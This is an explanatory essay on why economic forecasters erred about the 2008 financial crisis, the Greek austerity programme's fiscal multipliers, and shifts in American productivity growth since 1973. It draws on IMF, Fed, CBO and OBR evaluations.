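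### GDP figures that understated the fall

Early official statistics made the 2008 downturn look much milder than it was. In August, Makinen (2008) told members of Congress in *Current Economic Conditions and Selected Forecasts* that GDP had grown at annual rates of 0.9 per cent in the first quarter and 1.9 per cent in the second. By early September the second-quarter estimate had risen to 3.3 per cent, which the U.S. Treasury (2008) called solid. Net exports contributed 3.1 percentage points of that growth, so domestic spending was barely rising. Statisticians now estimate that output fell in the first quarter.

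In January 2009 the official figures showed GDP falling at an annual rate of 0.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2008. Statisticians later revised that to 2.1 per cent. They first estimated a fall of about 3.8 per cent for the fourth quarter, and now put it at more than 8 per cent.

These revisions make the forecasters' errors look larger. In early 2009, growth during 2008 appeared only mildly negative. Measured against that estimate, the New York Fed's October 2007 forecast was off by roughly 3 percentage points, rather than 5.9. Potter suggests judging forecasters on unemployment instead, because statisticians hardly revise it.

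Unemployment was also a clearer warning sign at the time. It rose from 5.7 to 6.1 per cent in August 2008, and the New York Fed's economists noted that it was climbing as fast as it usually does in recessions. Payroll figures were milder, and the economists attributed much of the difference to more people looking for work. Better GDP data might have alarmed them sooner, but would not have corrected the forecasts made in 2007, when the economy was still growing.

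### Why the forecasts missed the crisis

In June 2008 the Fed's Board staff estimated that houses had been overvalued by about 22 per cent at the 2006 peak. They projected that prices would keep falling throughout 2009, for a total drop of about 14 per cent. Yet they forecast economic growth of 2.4 per cent in 2009, with output never more than about 1.7 per cent below potential.

In the kind of models that forecasters used, a fall in house prices hurt the economy mainly by reducing homebuilding and, to a small extent, spending by homeowners whose wealth had fallen. The models made little or no allowance for banks running short of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Suppose a bank holds $100 of loans and securities, funded by $96 of borrowing and $4 of capital. A $1 loss leaves $99 of assets and $3 of capital. If the bank cannot raise new capital and wants to return to $25 of assets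 for every dollar of capital, it has to cut its assets by another $24, to $75, by reducing its lending or selling securities.

If many banks sell securities at once, prices fall and other banks that own the same securities lose money. Firms and households that cannot borrow cut their spending, more loans go bad, and the process repeats. Potter lists giving too little weight to this feedback as one of the New York Fed's three main errors. The other two were concluding that house prices were not clearly too high and paying too little attention to new kinds of mortgage finance.

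The Board's main model was also reassuring because its simulations assumed that the Fed would always respond to bad news by adjusting interest rates. New York Fed economists noticed that very different scenarios therefore produced similar results. Even in the "typical recession" scenario, the rate had to fall to about 0.4 per cent in 2009, and they warned that slightly worse conditions would take it to zero, where ordinary rate cuts stop working.

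Many economists also believed that housing losses would stay contained. Banks had been turning mortgages into securities and selling them to investors, and the IMF praised this practice for spreading risk. In April 2006 its economists concluded that a slowing housing market would probably have only a limited effect on the financial system. The IMF's stress tests of national banking systems did not usually account for later rounds of losses or a sudden loss of funding.

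Two decades of mild recessions had encouraged this confidence. In a 2012 post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, Ng and Tambalotti calculated that anyone who assumed the calm was permanent would have greatly underestimated the chance of a severe recession.

The institutions were also poorly organised to notice the problem. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office blames groupthink and the IMF's deference to American and British officials, who had better access to banking data. Almost half of the IMF country economists who answered a survey seldom or never used the IMF's own report on financial stability. The evaluators considered a lack of data a lesser problem, because staff had ignored or misread much of the information they already had on credit growth and household debt. In an interview with the Yale Program on Financial Stability (2022), Potter recalled that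 the New York Fed's research economists did not work closely enough with its bank supervisors.

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, was one of several people who saw the danger. In August 2005 he warned a Federal Reserve conference that new financial products could make a crisis worse. He described how a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks, which is close to what happened in 2007 and 2008. He called it a "low probability but highly costly downturn" and gave no date. The IMF's evaluators found that his warning had no effect on the IMF's work or its main publications.

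Some members of the IMF's board also objected to its optimism in 2005, and one urged action "to avert a crash". By mid-2006 American newspapers were running many stories about a housing bubble. Potter writes that Nouriel Roubini, an economist who doubted the calm would last, judged the risk of a very bad outcome far better than the New York Fed or most professional forecasters.

These warnings were right about the weakness in the financial system, but officials could not have turned them into a growth forecast for 2008. Potter also observes that very few economists at government agencies and large banks expected that a recession, if it came, would be so deep.

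Later research suggests that rising debt and asset prices can give useful warning of a financial crisis. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. When credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly for three years, the chance of a crisis within the next three was about 40 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent in normal times. *Answering the Queen* (Fouliard, Howell and colleagues, 2020) used machine learning to combine many forecasting models and reported predicting most systemic crises up to three years ahead.

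The researchers designed both studies after 2008, when they already knew which countries had suffered crises and which indicators had risen beforehand. Fouliard and colleagues tested their method only on data from after the period they used to fit it, which is a stronger test but does not remove that advantage. However, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, had already proposed the basic idea of combining credit and asset-price indicators in a 2002 paper.

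A 40 per cent warning would also have been wrong more often than right, and it would not have shown how far output would fall. Forecasters could reasonably have left the crisis out of their central forecasts in 2007, but the low probability they gave to a severe recession is harder to defend. The IMF also had little excuse for excluding advanced economies from the exercise it used to identify vulnerable countries.

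### What the institutions changed

In the spring of 2009 American regulators tested whether large banks had enough capital to survive a longer and deeper recession than most forecasters expected. The test could be useful even if regulators couldn't predict the recession, because banks that could keep lending through a severe slump would make one less likely. The Fed later ran such tests regularly.

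According to the IMF (2011), its managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, accepted that the IMF had not warned early or pointedly enough, and managers broadly endorsed the evaluators' recommendations. The IMF extended its search for vulnerable countries to advanced economies and began to discuss policy differences between departments at an earlier stage.

The New York Fed developed a model that takes account of borrowing costs in financial markets. Liberty Street Economics' *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018) compares the model's record after the recession with other forecasts. The model was about as accurate as private forecasters, and considerably more accurate on growth than the median projection of the Fed's committee. The comparison covers a slow recovery, so it does not test whether the model could anticipate another banking crisis.

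Stockton found that the Bank of England's new main model, Compass, still had very little financial detail in 2012. He suggested either adding more detail or making better use of separate models of the financial system. He also proposed that the Bank's staff produce their own forecast to challenge the committee's. In March 2013 the Bank of England (2013) responded to this review and two others, which together made 71 recommendations and suggestions. A decade later the Court commissioned another review of the Bank's forecasting from Bernanke.

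## Greece and the cost of austerity

In 2010 many European governments switched from stimulus spending to cutting their budget deficits. Many forecasters underestimated how much these cuts would reduce output. The best-known case is Greece, where the forecast helped set the terms of an IMF loan.

Greece had borrowed cheaply since adopting the euro. In October 2009 a new government announced that the year's budget deficit would be about 12.5 per cent of GDP instead of 4 per cent, and by the following spring investors would no longer lend to it. The IMF and the other euro countries agreed to lend €110 billion over three years, and the IMF (2010) approved its €30 billion share on 9 May. In return, Greece promised spending cuts and tax rises worth 11 per cent of GDP by 2013, on top of measures worth 5 per cent already taken in 2010. It also promised reforms to make its economy more competitive.

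### The forecast and the outturn

In the IMF's *Greece* (2010), the report behind the loan, IMF staff forecast that output would shrink for two years and then recover from 2012, as investors regained confidence and the reforms took effect. The IMF's *Greece* (2013) evaluates the programme and gives the actual figures.

| Year | Growth forecast, May 2010 | Growth outturn | Forecast error | Unemployment forecast, May 2010 | Unemployment outturn |
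|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | −4.0 | −4.9 | +0.9 | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| 2011 | −2.6 | −7.1 | +4.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| 2012 | 1.1 | −6.4 | +7.5 | 14.8 | 24.2 |
| 2013 | 2.1 | −4.2* | +6.3* | 14.3 | 27.0* |
| 2014 | 2.1 | 0.6* | +1.5* | 14.1 | 26.0* |

Growth and unemployment are in per cent. An asterisk marks a figure based on the IMF's mid-2013 projections, because the year was not yet over.

By 2012 Greek GDP was 17 per cent lower than in 2009, while IMF staff had forecast a fall of 5.5 per cent. The forecast error for 2010 was small, but it depends on which version of the data is used. Just before revising their figures in October 2012, Greek statisticians put the 2010 fall at about 3.5 per cent, which made the forecast look slightly too pessimistic. IMF staff largely kept their original growth forecasts until December 2011, by which time output was falling far faster than they had expected.

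### Why the cuts cost more than expected

A fiscal multiplier is the amount by which output changes when the government changes its spending or taxes by one unit. IMF staff at first assumed a multiplier of 0.5 for Greece, meaning they expected a €1 billion spending cut to reduce output by €500 million. They doubled the multiplier to 1 in later versions of the programme.

Suppose a government cuts spending by 3 per cent of GDP in an economy that would otherwise have grown by 1 per cent, and loses 40 cents of tax revenue for every euro of lost output.

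| Per cent of GDP | Multiplier of 0.5 | Multiplier of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 |
| Growth | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 |
| Tax revenue lost | 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8 |
| Reduction in the deficit | 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 | 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 |

Suppose a government makes cuts worth 3 per cent of GDP, and forecasters assume a multiplier of 0.5 when the true one is 1.5. Their growth forecast will be 3 points too high, and the deficit will fall by 1.2 per cent of GDP instead of the planned 2.4. To meet the original target, the government would have to cut 6 per cent of GDP, and output would fall by 9 per cent. Something similar happened in Greece, where the IMF and its partners did not relax the deficit targets until December 2011, and the government had to add new measures worth 10.5 per cent of GDP for 2011 to 2014.

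Multipliers are often small because lower interest rates and a cheaper currency can raise other spending when a government cuts back. In 2010 the European Central Bank's main rate was already down to 1 per cent, and Greece had no currency of its own to devalue. Weak banks also make multipliers larger, because households and firms that cannot borrow have to spend less as soon as their income falls. IMF staff wrote in 2010 that Greek multipliers were "bound to be large" because the economy traded relatively little with other countries, but they still assumed a multiplier of 0.5.

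A rough calculation suggests that assuming a multiplier of 0.5 could explain the error up to 2011. The programme called for tightening of 10.3 per cent of GDP between 2009 and 2011, measured by the budget balance before interest and adjusted for the recession. With a multiplier of 1 instead of 0.5, tightening on that scale would reduce output by about 5 more percentage points. Output in 2011 was about 5 points lower, relative to 2009, than the staff had forecast. The match is partly luck, since Greece actually tightened by 12.7 per cent of GDP.

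In 2012 the gap grew to about 12 points, although the original programme called for austerity measures worth only another 2 per cent of GDP that year. The extra cuts explain some of this, but IMF evaluators also point to stalled reforms, political turmoil and open talk among European leaders of Greece leaving the euro. They argue that a deep recession was unavoidable. If Greece had defaulted in 2010, it would have had to balance its budget before interest almost at once.

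### Testing the multiplier across Europe

Economists disagreed in 2010 about the effects of austerity. Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, denied that it threatened growth, and some policymakers thought the boost to confidence could outweigh the direct effect of the cuts. Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and Daniel Leigh examined the question using the IMF's own forecasts in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013).

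They used the forecasts that the IMF made in April 2010 for 26 European economies. Their equation is:

growth forecast error for 2010–11 = *a* + *b* × planned tightening for 2010–11

Planned tightening is the forecast change in the budget balance, as a percentage of potential GDP, excluding one-off items and the effects of the business cycle. If forecasters had used the right multipliers, planned tightening would not help predict their errors, and *b* would be zero.

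Blanchard and Leigh estimated *b* at 1.1 and *a* at −0.8. A country that planned no tightening therefore tended to grow 0.8 points more over the two years than the IMF had forecast, while one that planned to tighten by 3 per cent of GDP tended to grow 2.5 points less. Differences in planned tightening account for about half of the variation in the errors. Average growth across all 26 countries was 0.2 points higher than forecast, so the problem was not visible in the average error.

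The coefficient estimates how far the assumed multiplier fell short of the true one. Forecasters seldom state the multiplier they assume, but earlier research suggests it was about 0.5. Adding the coefficient of 1.1 gives a true multiplier of about 1.6, and Blanchard and Leigh conclude that actual multipliers were "substantially above 1" early in the crisis.

The *Financial Times* questioned whether the result would survive a different choice of countries and years. Blanchard and Leigh reported the following estimates in reply:

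| Sample | Estimate of *b* | Statistically significant at 5 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 European economies, forecasts made in 2010 | 1.10 | Yes |
| The same, without Germany and Greece | 0.78 | Yes |
| The same, without five countries with IMF programmes | 0.81 | Yes |
| The 26 and ten other advanced economies | 0.54 | No |
| European economies, forecasts made in 2011 | 0.47 | No |
| European economies, forecasts made in 2012 | 0.36 | Yes |
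| Forecasts made between 1997 and 2008 | 0.08 | No |

They blame the weak result for the wider group mostly on New Zealand, where an earthquake hit after the IMF had made its forecast, and Singapore, which boomed unexpectedly. Using a method that gives less weight to such outliers, they estimate *b* at 0.96. They accept that the relationship was weaker for forecasts made in 2011, and suggest that forecasters had learned from their errors or that multipliers had fallen. CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecaster, later applied the same method and found no evidence that multipliers were still higher than before the crisis.

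Another objection is that the countries planning the deepest cuts also had the heaviest debts and the weakest banks, so these problems may have caused some of the damage attributed to the cuts. Blanchard and Leigh added measures of these problems to the equation, using only what forecasters could have known in early 2010, and the estimate hardly changed. Some critics also wanted to include the later rise in governments' borrowing costs. Blanchard and Leigh object that borrowing costs may have risen because growth was weaker than expected, but *b* is still 0.84 when those costs are included.

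With only 26 countries, adding control variables cannot settle the matter. Still, the pattern fits the explanation, since the effect was strong where interest rates could hardly fall, and Blanchard and Leigh found no similar effect before the crisis or in 14 emerging economies outside Europe. They also stress that a high multiplier does not by itself make deficit cutting a mistake, because governments must also weigh debt and other long-term pressures.

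### Britain's official forecasters disagree

Britain is one of the 26 countries, but a group average can hide large differences between countries. Critics argued that the OBR's multipliers were too low when the British government announced large spending cuts in 2010. The OBR examined this in its annual evaluations between 2012 and 2017 and found limited evidence that its multipliers were too low or faded too quickly. It restated that conclusion in June 2026.

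The OBR uses first-year multipliers of 0.33 for taxes, 0.45 for departments' day-to-day spending, 0.6 for welfare and similar spending, and 1.0 for public investment. It reduces each to zero by the fifth year because it expects private activity to gradually replace what the government has withdrawn. These figures cover only the effect on demand. The OBR estimates any effect on potential output separately, so its multipliers are not directly comparable with those of other institutions.

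The new analysis in the 2026 report examines a fiscal expansion rather than austerity. In October 2024 the government announced plans that would add £35 billion, or 1.2 per cent of GDP, to borrowing in 2025-26. The OBR judged that this would raise GDP by about 0.6 per cent that year, and it forecast growth of 2 per cent in 2025. If its multipliers had been too low, growth should have beaten the forecast, other things being equal, but growth was 1.4 per cent. The OBR concludes that its multipliers were probably not too low, though it lists other possible reasons for the shortfall, including American trade policy.

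This result has little bearing on the dispute about 2010. By late 2024 the British economy was close to full capacity, and the OBR expected the extra borrowing to push interest rates up. Even economists who think multipliers were high in 2010 would expect a small one in those conditions. The OBR's earlier reviews are more relevant, but "limited evidence" does not rule out a higher figure, especially as the OBR calls all such estimates highly uncertain. Britain's separate currency does not obviously explain the disagreement either, since Blanchard and Leigh found no significant difference between countries that used or tracked the euro and the rest.

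### Did the lender's interest bias the forecast?

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found in a 2014 study of forecast quality that IMF forecasts tended to be too optimistic in large, high-profile loan programmes. Greece's loan was the largest in the IMF's history relative to the country's financial stake in the organisation.

The IMF had a reason to want a favourable forecast, because its rules allowed a loan of this size only if the borrower's debt was sustainable with high probability. According to *Living with Rules* (Schadler, 2016), a background paper for the Independent Evaluation Office, staff assessed Greece's debt before the board approved the loan and could not conclude that it met this standard, even if the government did everything it had promised. At the meeting where it approved the loan, the board added an exception for cases in which a crisis was likely to spread to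 other countries.

The staff still had to present a central forecast in which the debt was sustainable, and this depended on growth returning in 2012. Debt fell to about 120 per cent of GDP by 2020 in that forecast, but exceeded 220 per cent when the staff tested a combination of fairly mild shocks. A more pessimistic central forecast would have strengthened the case for making private lenders accept losses at the outset, which the euro countries had ruled out.

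Some evidence suggests that the IMF's forecasts for Greece were not biased. In May 2010 the private consensus was more optimistic than the IMF, forecasting falls in output of 3.6 per cent in 2010 and 1.6 per cent in 2011. Blanchard and Leigh also found a link between planned tightening and growth errors in the forecasts of the OECD and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a private research firm, neither of which had lent to Greece. *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (Beaudry and Willems, 2018) examined the IMF's forecasts for its member countries since 1990 and found no strong evidence of extra optimism during loan programmes after allowing for each country's usual forecast error.

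These comparisons suggest that a shared mistake about multipliers explains the 2011 error better than a lender's bias does. They are less useful for 2012, when the error was largest, because the published comparison with the consensus covers only the first two years. The case for the loan depended most on the forecast recovery, which the IMF's own evaluators call optimistic. They add that the IMF, the European Commission and the European Central Bank sometimes disagreed markedly about growth, but generally settled their positions before they met the Greek government. A lender's bias is therefore plausible for the later years, though unproven.

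### What an optimistic forecast can cost

Beaudry and Willems also examined whether optimism about growth makes a later recession more likely. A simple comparison cannot answer this, because any recession makes the forecasts before it look too optimistic. The IMF rotates the officials who lead its country teams, so Beaudry and Willems measured how optimistic each official had been about other countries and used that to isolate optimism unrelated to a country's own prospects. This works only if the IMF does not tend to send optimistic officials to countries that are heading for trouble.

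Combining this measure with the team's error for the first year, they estimated that overestimating average growth two and three years ahead by one percentage point raised the chance of a recession in the third year by about 8 percentage points. The overall rate was 25 per cent, counting any year in which GDP per person fell as a recession. Debt is the likely mechanism, since governments and private borrowers borrowed more after more optimistic forecasts. The effect did not appear among advanced economies alone, perhaps because their governments rely less on the IMF's figures, so the study is not direct evidence about Greece.

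Optimistic forecasts made it easier to postpone reducing Greece's debt. In the spring of 2010, more than ten commentators, including Raghuram Rajan and Nouriel Roubini, who had both warned of trouble before 2008, said that Greece would have to restructure its debt or default. The restructuring came in March 2012 and cut privately held debt by about 60 per cent. The evaluators credit the delay with giving the euro area time to build defences for its other weak members, but they think it probably deepened the Greek recession. It also allowed many private creditors to get out before the losses, leaving taxpayers in other countries with more of the risk.

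## Three breaks in American productivity growth since 1973

Forecasters estimate potential output using an assumption about productivity growth, so a wrong assumption distorts every year of a medium-term forecast. The trend in American labour productivity has changed three times since 1973, and CBO lists these changes among the main causes of forecasters' errors. CBO's figures cover nonfarm businesses and end in 2022.

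| Period | Labour productivity growth, per cent a year | Growth forecasts early in the period | When forecasters changed their assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 2.8 | | |
| 1974–96 | 1.5 | Too high | By early 1983 at the latest |
| 1997–2005 | Over 3 | Too low | 1999 to 2001 |
| 2006–22 | 1.4 | Too high | CBO had changed its method by 2017 |

### The slowdown of the 1970s

Productivity growth fell during the recession that began in late 1973 and did not recover with the economy. A forecaster who kept assuming 2.8 per cent growth when the new trend was 1.5 would have overestimated output by more than 6 per cent after five years. Most forecasters made this mistake in the later 1970s, but CBO does not estimate how much of their error in forecasting growth came from it. CBO's own record begins in 1976 and its Blue Chip data in 1979, so the consensus cannot be judged on the years just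 after the break.

The same mistake affected inflation forecasts, through the cost of the labour that goes into each unit of output:

growth of unit labour costs = growth of hourly pay − growth of labour productivity

If pay rises by 8 per cent a year, unit labour costs rise by 5.2 per cent with the old productivity trend and by 6.5 per cent with the new one. Firms tend to pass higher costs on to customers. CBO thinks this helps to explain why forecasters repeatedly underestimated inflation in the late 1970s, though oil prices also rose sharply.

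By February 1983 Federal Reserve staff had cut their estimate of trend productivity growth to about 1 per cent, from 2.5 per cent earlier in the post-war period, according to *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011), which uses transcripts of the Fed's rate-setting committee. Productivity then grew quickly as the economy recovered, and many people concluded that the trend had risen to 2 per cent or more. They were wrong, and Fed economists remembered this when a similar question came up in the 1990s.

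### How computers raised growth

Capital and total factor productivity both contribute to labour productivity:

growth of labour productivity = *a* × growth of capital per hour worked + growth of total factor productivity

Computers raised both parts of productivity growth in the late 1990s. Chip and computer makers became much more efficient, which raised total factor productivity directly. As their products got cheaper, firms in the rest of the economy bought more equipment, which gave each worker more capital.

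Business investment grew by about 5 per cent a year between 1990 and 1995 and by about 11 per cent a year from the end of 1995 to mid-2000, according to a review for the Chicago Fed (Krane, 2003). Two studies from 2000 attributed about half of the acceleration in productivity to extra capital per hour worked, and between 60 and 100 per cent of that extra capital was high-technology equipment.

Firms had been buying computers for years before this. One study of several hundred large companies between 1987 and 1991 estimated that computers earned an annual return of about 50 per cent after depreciation. But computing equipment made up only about 2 per cent of large firms' tangible assets in 1987, rising to 8 per cent by 1996, so even a high return could hardly affect national figures at first. Firms also had to reorganise their work. The economic historian Paul David had found the same delay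 with electric power, which took decades to raise productivity because factories had to be redesigned around it.

The economist Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that productivity had not accelerated in nearly 90 per cent of the economy. Later data confirmed that the trend had changed, but in 2003 Krane was still unsure how much of the improvement was permanent.

### Four years of low forecasts

The table shows forecasts, published early in each year, of growth from the fourth quarter of the previous year to the fourth quarter of that year. The Fed's figure is the midpoint of its committee's main range.

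| Year | Fed committee | Administration | CBO | Blue Chip | Outturn, early estimate | Outturn, 2002 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 1997 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 1998 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 1999 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 2000 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 2001 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

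The average error for 1996 to 1999, measured against the early estimates, was −1.5 percentage points for the Fed, −1.7 for Blue Chip and −1.8 for both CBO and the administration. From 1980 to 1995 their average errors had been close to zero, and none of the four had erred in the same direction four years running. Krane puts the chance of a single error as large as these averages at about one in six. If errors were independent from year to year, the chance of four such errors in a row would be about one in 1,300.

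The forecasters treated each surprise as temporary. In the first half of 1998, annualized growth beat the Blue Chip forecast by 1.5 percentage points, but the panel raised its forecast for the second half by only 0.3 points. Krane found that since the early 1980s, new data had changed their forecasts for the next few months but left their year-ahead forecasts close to their estimate of the long-run trend. They did the same in the late 1990s, even though the trend itself had changed.

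The forecasters were slow to revise that estimate. These are their long-run assumptions for labour productivity growth, in per cent a year:

| Published early in | Administration | CBO | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–98 | 1.2–1.3 | 1.1–1.5 | 1.3–1.5 |
| 1999 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2002 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Productivity grew by 2.5 per cent a year between the end of 1995 and the end of 2000. CBO was the first to raise its productivity forecast, in 1999, about three years after the acceleration began. The administration and most private forecasters followed a year later. Blue Chip published no productivity assumption, but its long-run GDP forecast rose from 2.5 per cent in 1999 to 3.1 per cent in 2000.

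Productivity may explain only part of the forecast error in the late 1990s. Schuh (2001), in *An Evaluation of Recent Macroeconomic Forecast Errors*, found that private forecasts underestimated growth by an average of 1.9 percentage points a year from 1996 to 2000. Forecasters had tended to underestimate growth in the past when inflation and interest rates were low, as they were in those years. Correcting for this tendency removes 0.9 to 1.2 points of the error. Schuh suggests that an unnoticed rise in trend productivity could account for the rest, up to 1 point a year.

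That split is uncertain. Schuh estimated the correction from data that included the late 1990s, so it partly reflects the errors it is meant to explain. Faster productivity growth also lowers inflation, so the two explanations overlap. Still, nearly every individual forecaster in Schuh's surveys underestimated growth, which makes it unlikely that the consensus ignored a better method already in use.

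### Greenspan's argument

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed throughout the 1990s, suspected a rise in trend productivity growth long before the official statistics showed one. In August 1992 he asked the staff whether the trend could be higher than their estimate of 1 per cent. David Stockton, a Fed economist, replied that it was possible but that he "wouldn't bet on it". Productivity normally jumps early in a recovery, and Stockton reminded the committee of the disappointment of the 1980s.

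That December, Greenspan suggested that firms had gained little from computers until then because they lacked the software to use them well. Much of his evidence came from business people who told him they were changing how their factories worked. By December 1995 he was telling the committee that the productivity data were "lousy", though he thought it would take five to ten years to be sure he was right.

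He also reasoned from profits. Companies were paying their workers more and earning higher profits without raising prices much, which was possible only if productivity was rising faster than the statistics showed.

In 1996 Alan Greenspan asked two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to examine productivity in different kinds of business. They found that official data showed productivity in unincorporated service firms falling by about half a per cent a year for two decades. Few economists found this believable. Statisticians measure a firm's sales in dollars fairly well, so the most likely source of error was the price indexes used to adjust for inflation. If sales rise by 5 per cent and the index shows prices rising by 4 per cent, measured output rises by 1 per cent. But if prices actually rise by only 2 per cent, output rises by 3 per cent.

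Greenspan used the study to argue against colleagues who wanted to raise interest rates immediately. They had reason to worry about inflation because unemployment was 5.1 per cent that August, the lowest in seven years (Tran 1996, *How the Fed helped the US*). The committee left rates unchanged in September.

The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Federal Open Market Committee Meeting* (November 1996) shows that the staff accepted part of his case. Michael Prell, the research director, said that GDP growth might have been underestimated, and Stockton thought consumer price inflation was overstated by 0.5 to 1.5 points a year. But the staff had not raised their estimate of the trend. Robert Parry, president of the San Francisco Fed, still put trend GDP growth at 2 per cent. After his equations overpredicted inflation by a wide margin, he lowered his inflation forecast, but he thought the usual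 link between low unemployment and rising prices might soon return.

In May 1998 the staff raised their estimate of trend productivity growth to 1.5 per cent, still about half the average that CBO now reports for 1997 to 2005.

### How far Greenspan was right

Greenspan was right on the most important point, that productivity had accelerated. Later revisions to the data showed the acceleration, and consumer price inflation averaged only 2.4 per cent in the second half of the 1990s despite low unemployment. An earlier rise in interest rates would have slowed the economy to prevent inflation that did not arrive.

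Accounts of Greenspan's foresight are often too favourable. He first made the argument in 1992, but CBO dates the acceleration to 1996 or 1997. According to data published soon afterwards, productivity grew by only 1.1 per cent a year between the end of 1991 and the end of 1995. A forecaster who had adopted his view in 1992 would have been too optimistic for about four years.

The argument about bad data was also weaker than it looked. The American Prospect objects that if the official statistics understated productivity growth, they understated GDP growth by as much, so the economy had no more spare capacity than people thought. On this view, the real disagreement was about how low unemployment could go before inflation rose. The objection is sound as far as it goes. The error Corrado and Slifman found went back 20 years, so it was not evidence that growth had recently sped up.

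His reasoning from pay, prices and profits was better evidence of a recent change, as were the figures for non-financial corporations. These companies account for about 70 per cent of business output outside farming, and the Minneapolis Fed's *Improving Our Understanding of Productivity* also prefers their figures to the broader measure. In 1998 their hourly pay rose by 4 per cent and their productivity by 3.8 per cent, so their unit labour costs rose by only 0.2 per cent.

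His view hardly affected the Fed's published forecasts. The committee's growth forecasts for 1996 to 1999 were only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points closer to actual growth than those of the other forecasters.

Even after the Fed recognised the new trend, it was unclear how policy should respond. In June 1998 Greenspan described how faster productivity growth raised expected profits and therefore share prices, which encouraged people to spend more, so demand could grow before the extra supply arrived. In a late-1990s staff simulation with productivity growth 1 percentage point higher for a decade, inflation eventually picked up if unemployment stayed low. Anderson and Kliesen conclude that the committee first welcomed the productivity gains and later saw them as an inflation risk.

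### The investment bust of 2001

By early 2000 forecasters had accepted the new trend and expected growth of around 3 per cent to continue. They then overestimated business investment. In August 2000 respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters expected it to grow at an annual rate of 10.5 per cent in the second half of the year, but investment barely changed. In February 2001 they forecast a rise of 4.5 per cent over the year, but investment fell by 9.4 per cent.

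Krane uses a simple equation to show why investment is so volatile:

investment ÷ capital stock at the start of the year = growth rate of the capital stock + depreciation rate

Suppose firms own $100 billion of computers, which lose 30 per cent of their value each year, and want 10 per cent more computing capital. They have to spend $40 billion to raise the stock to $110 billion. If they decide the next year that this is enough, they need to spend only $33 billion to replace what wears out. Spending falls by 17.5 per cent even though firms have as much computing capital as before and it is just as useful. If they conclude that they bought too much, spending falls further.

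Firms and investors reconsidered in 2000, when share prices fell, especially in technology. The recession began in March 2001. Three months earlier, the consensus forecast for growth in 2001 was 3 per cent, according to Prospect's *Inefficient markets*. Even the ten most pessimistic Blue Chip forecasters expected growth of 1.2 per cent as late as February 2001.

Many commentators had warned that technology shares were overvalued, some of them for years. Krane points out that a forecaster who had acted on those warnings earlier would have underestimated growth in the late 1990s by even more than the consensus did.

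Productivity normally weakens in a recession, but from early 2001 to the third quarter of 2002 it grew at an annual rate of about 4 per cent. Forecasters had therefore been broadly right about the technology when they raised their estimates of trend productivity growth in 2000, but they still missed a recession that started in the industries making and buying that technology.

### The slowdown after 2005

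The fast growth lasted about nine years. From 2006 to 2022 productivity grew by an average of 1.4 per cent a year, close to the rate that forecasters had assumed before the boom. Forecasts published in early 2002 assumed 2.1 to 2.2 per cent, which was 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points above the 2006–2022 average. CBO's 2023 review finds that both CBO and the Fed have tended to overestimate growth since 2000. The recessions of 2001 and 2008 account for some of this, so productivity does not explain all of it.

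Forecasters took a long time to adapt. In October 2017, more than a decade after the slowdown began, CBO reported that in recent years it had changed how it forecast productivity growth, partly because of past errors. The financial crisis made the change in trend harder to see, because a weak economy temporarily lowers productivity growth even when the trend is intact.

Official growth forecasts now differ by about as much as productivity growth slowed in 1974. CBO (2026) projects that potential output will grow by 2.1 per cent a year until 2030 and by 1.8 per cent a year from 2031 to 2036, when it expects productivity to grow more slowly. The White House expects GDP to grow by 3.0 per cent a year over its 11-year budget period, assuming Congress adopts the president's policies. The difference is about 1 point a year, compared with 1.3 points for the 1974 slowdown.

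### Why forecasters recognise breaks late

Quarterly productivity figures are erratic. In August 1993 Wayne Angell, a Fed governor, complained that business productivity had apparently fallen for two consecutive quarters, at rates of about 1.5 and 2.5 per cent, while manufacturing productivity was rising by 4.5 to 5 per cent. Productivity also rises and falls with the business cycle, so a good year early in a recovery is a poor guide to the trend. The late 1990s were unusual because productivity growth sped up four or five years after the recession had ended, so forecasters could notice the change only late in the expansion.

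The first published figures can also fail to show a break in productivity growth. In revised data, productivity growth over four quarters was above its 1980s trend of 1.4 per cent in every quarter from early 1996 to early 2001. But the figures available in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration and matched the forecast by the White House's economic advisers that productivity would grow by 1.2 per cent a year until 2002. An early official estimate put GDP growth in 1996 at 3.1 per cent, but by 2002 the official figure was 4.1 per cent.

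Some revisions change what counts as output. The 1999 revision counted software as investment, which added 0.4 percentage points a year to measured growth. Between early 1999 and early 2000, forecasters raised their assumed productivity trend by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Half or more of that increase may therefore reflect the new definition rather than recognition of a real change in productivity growth.

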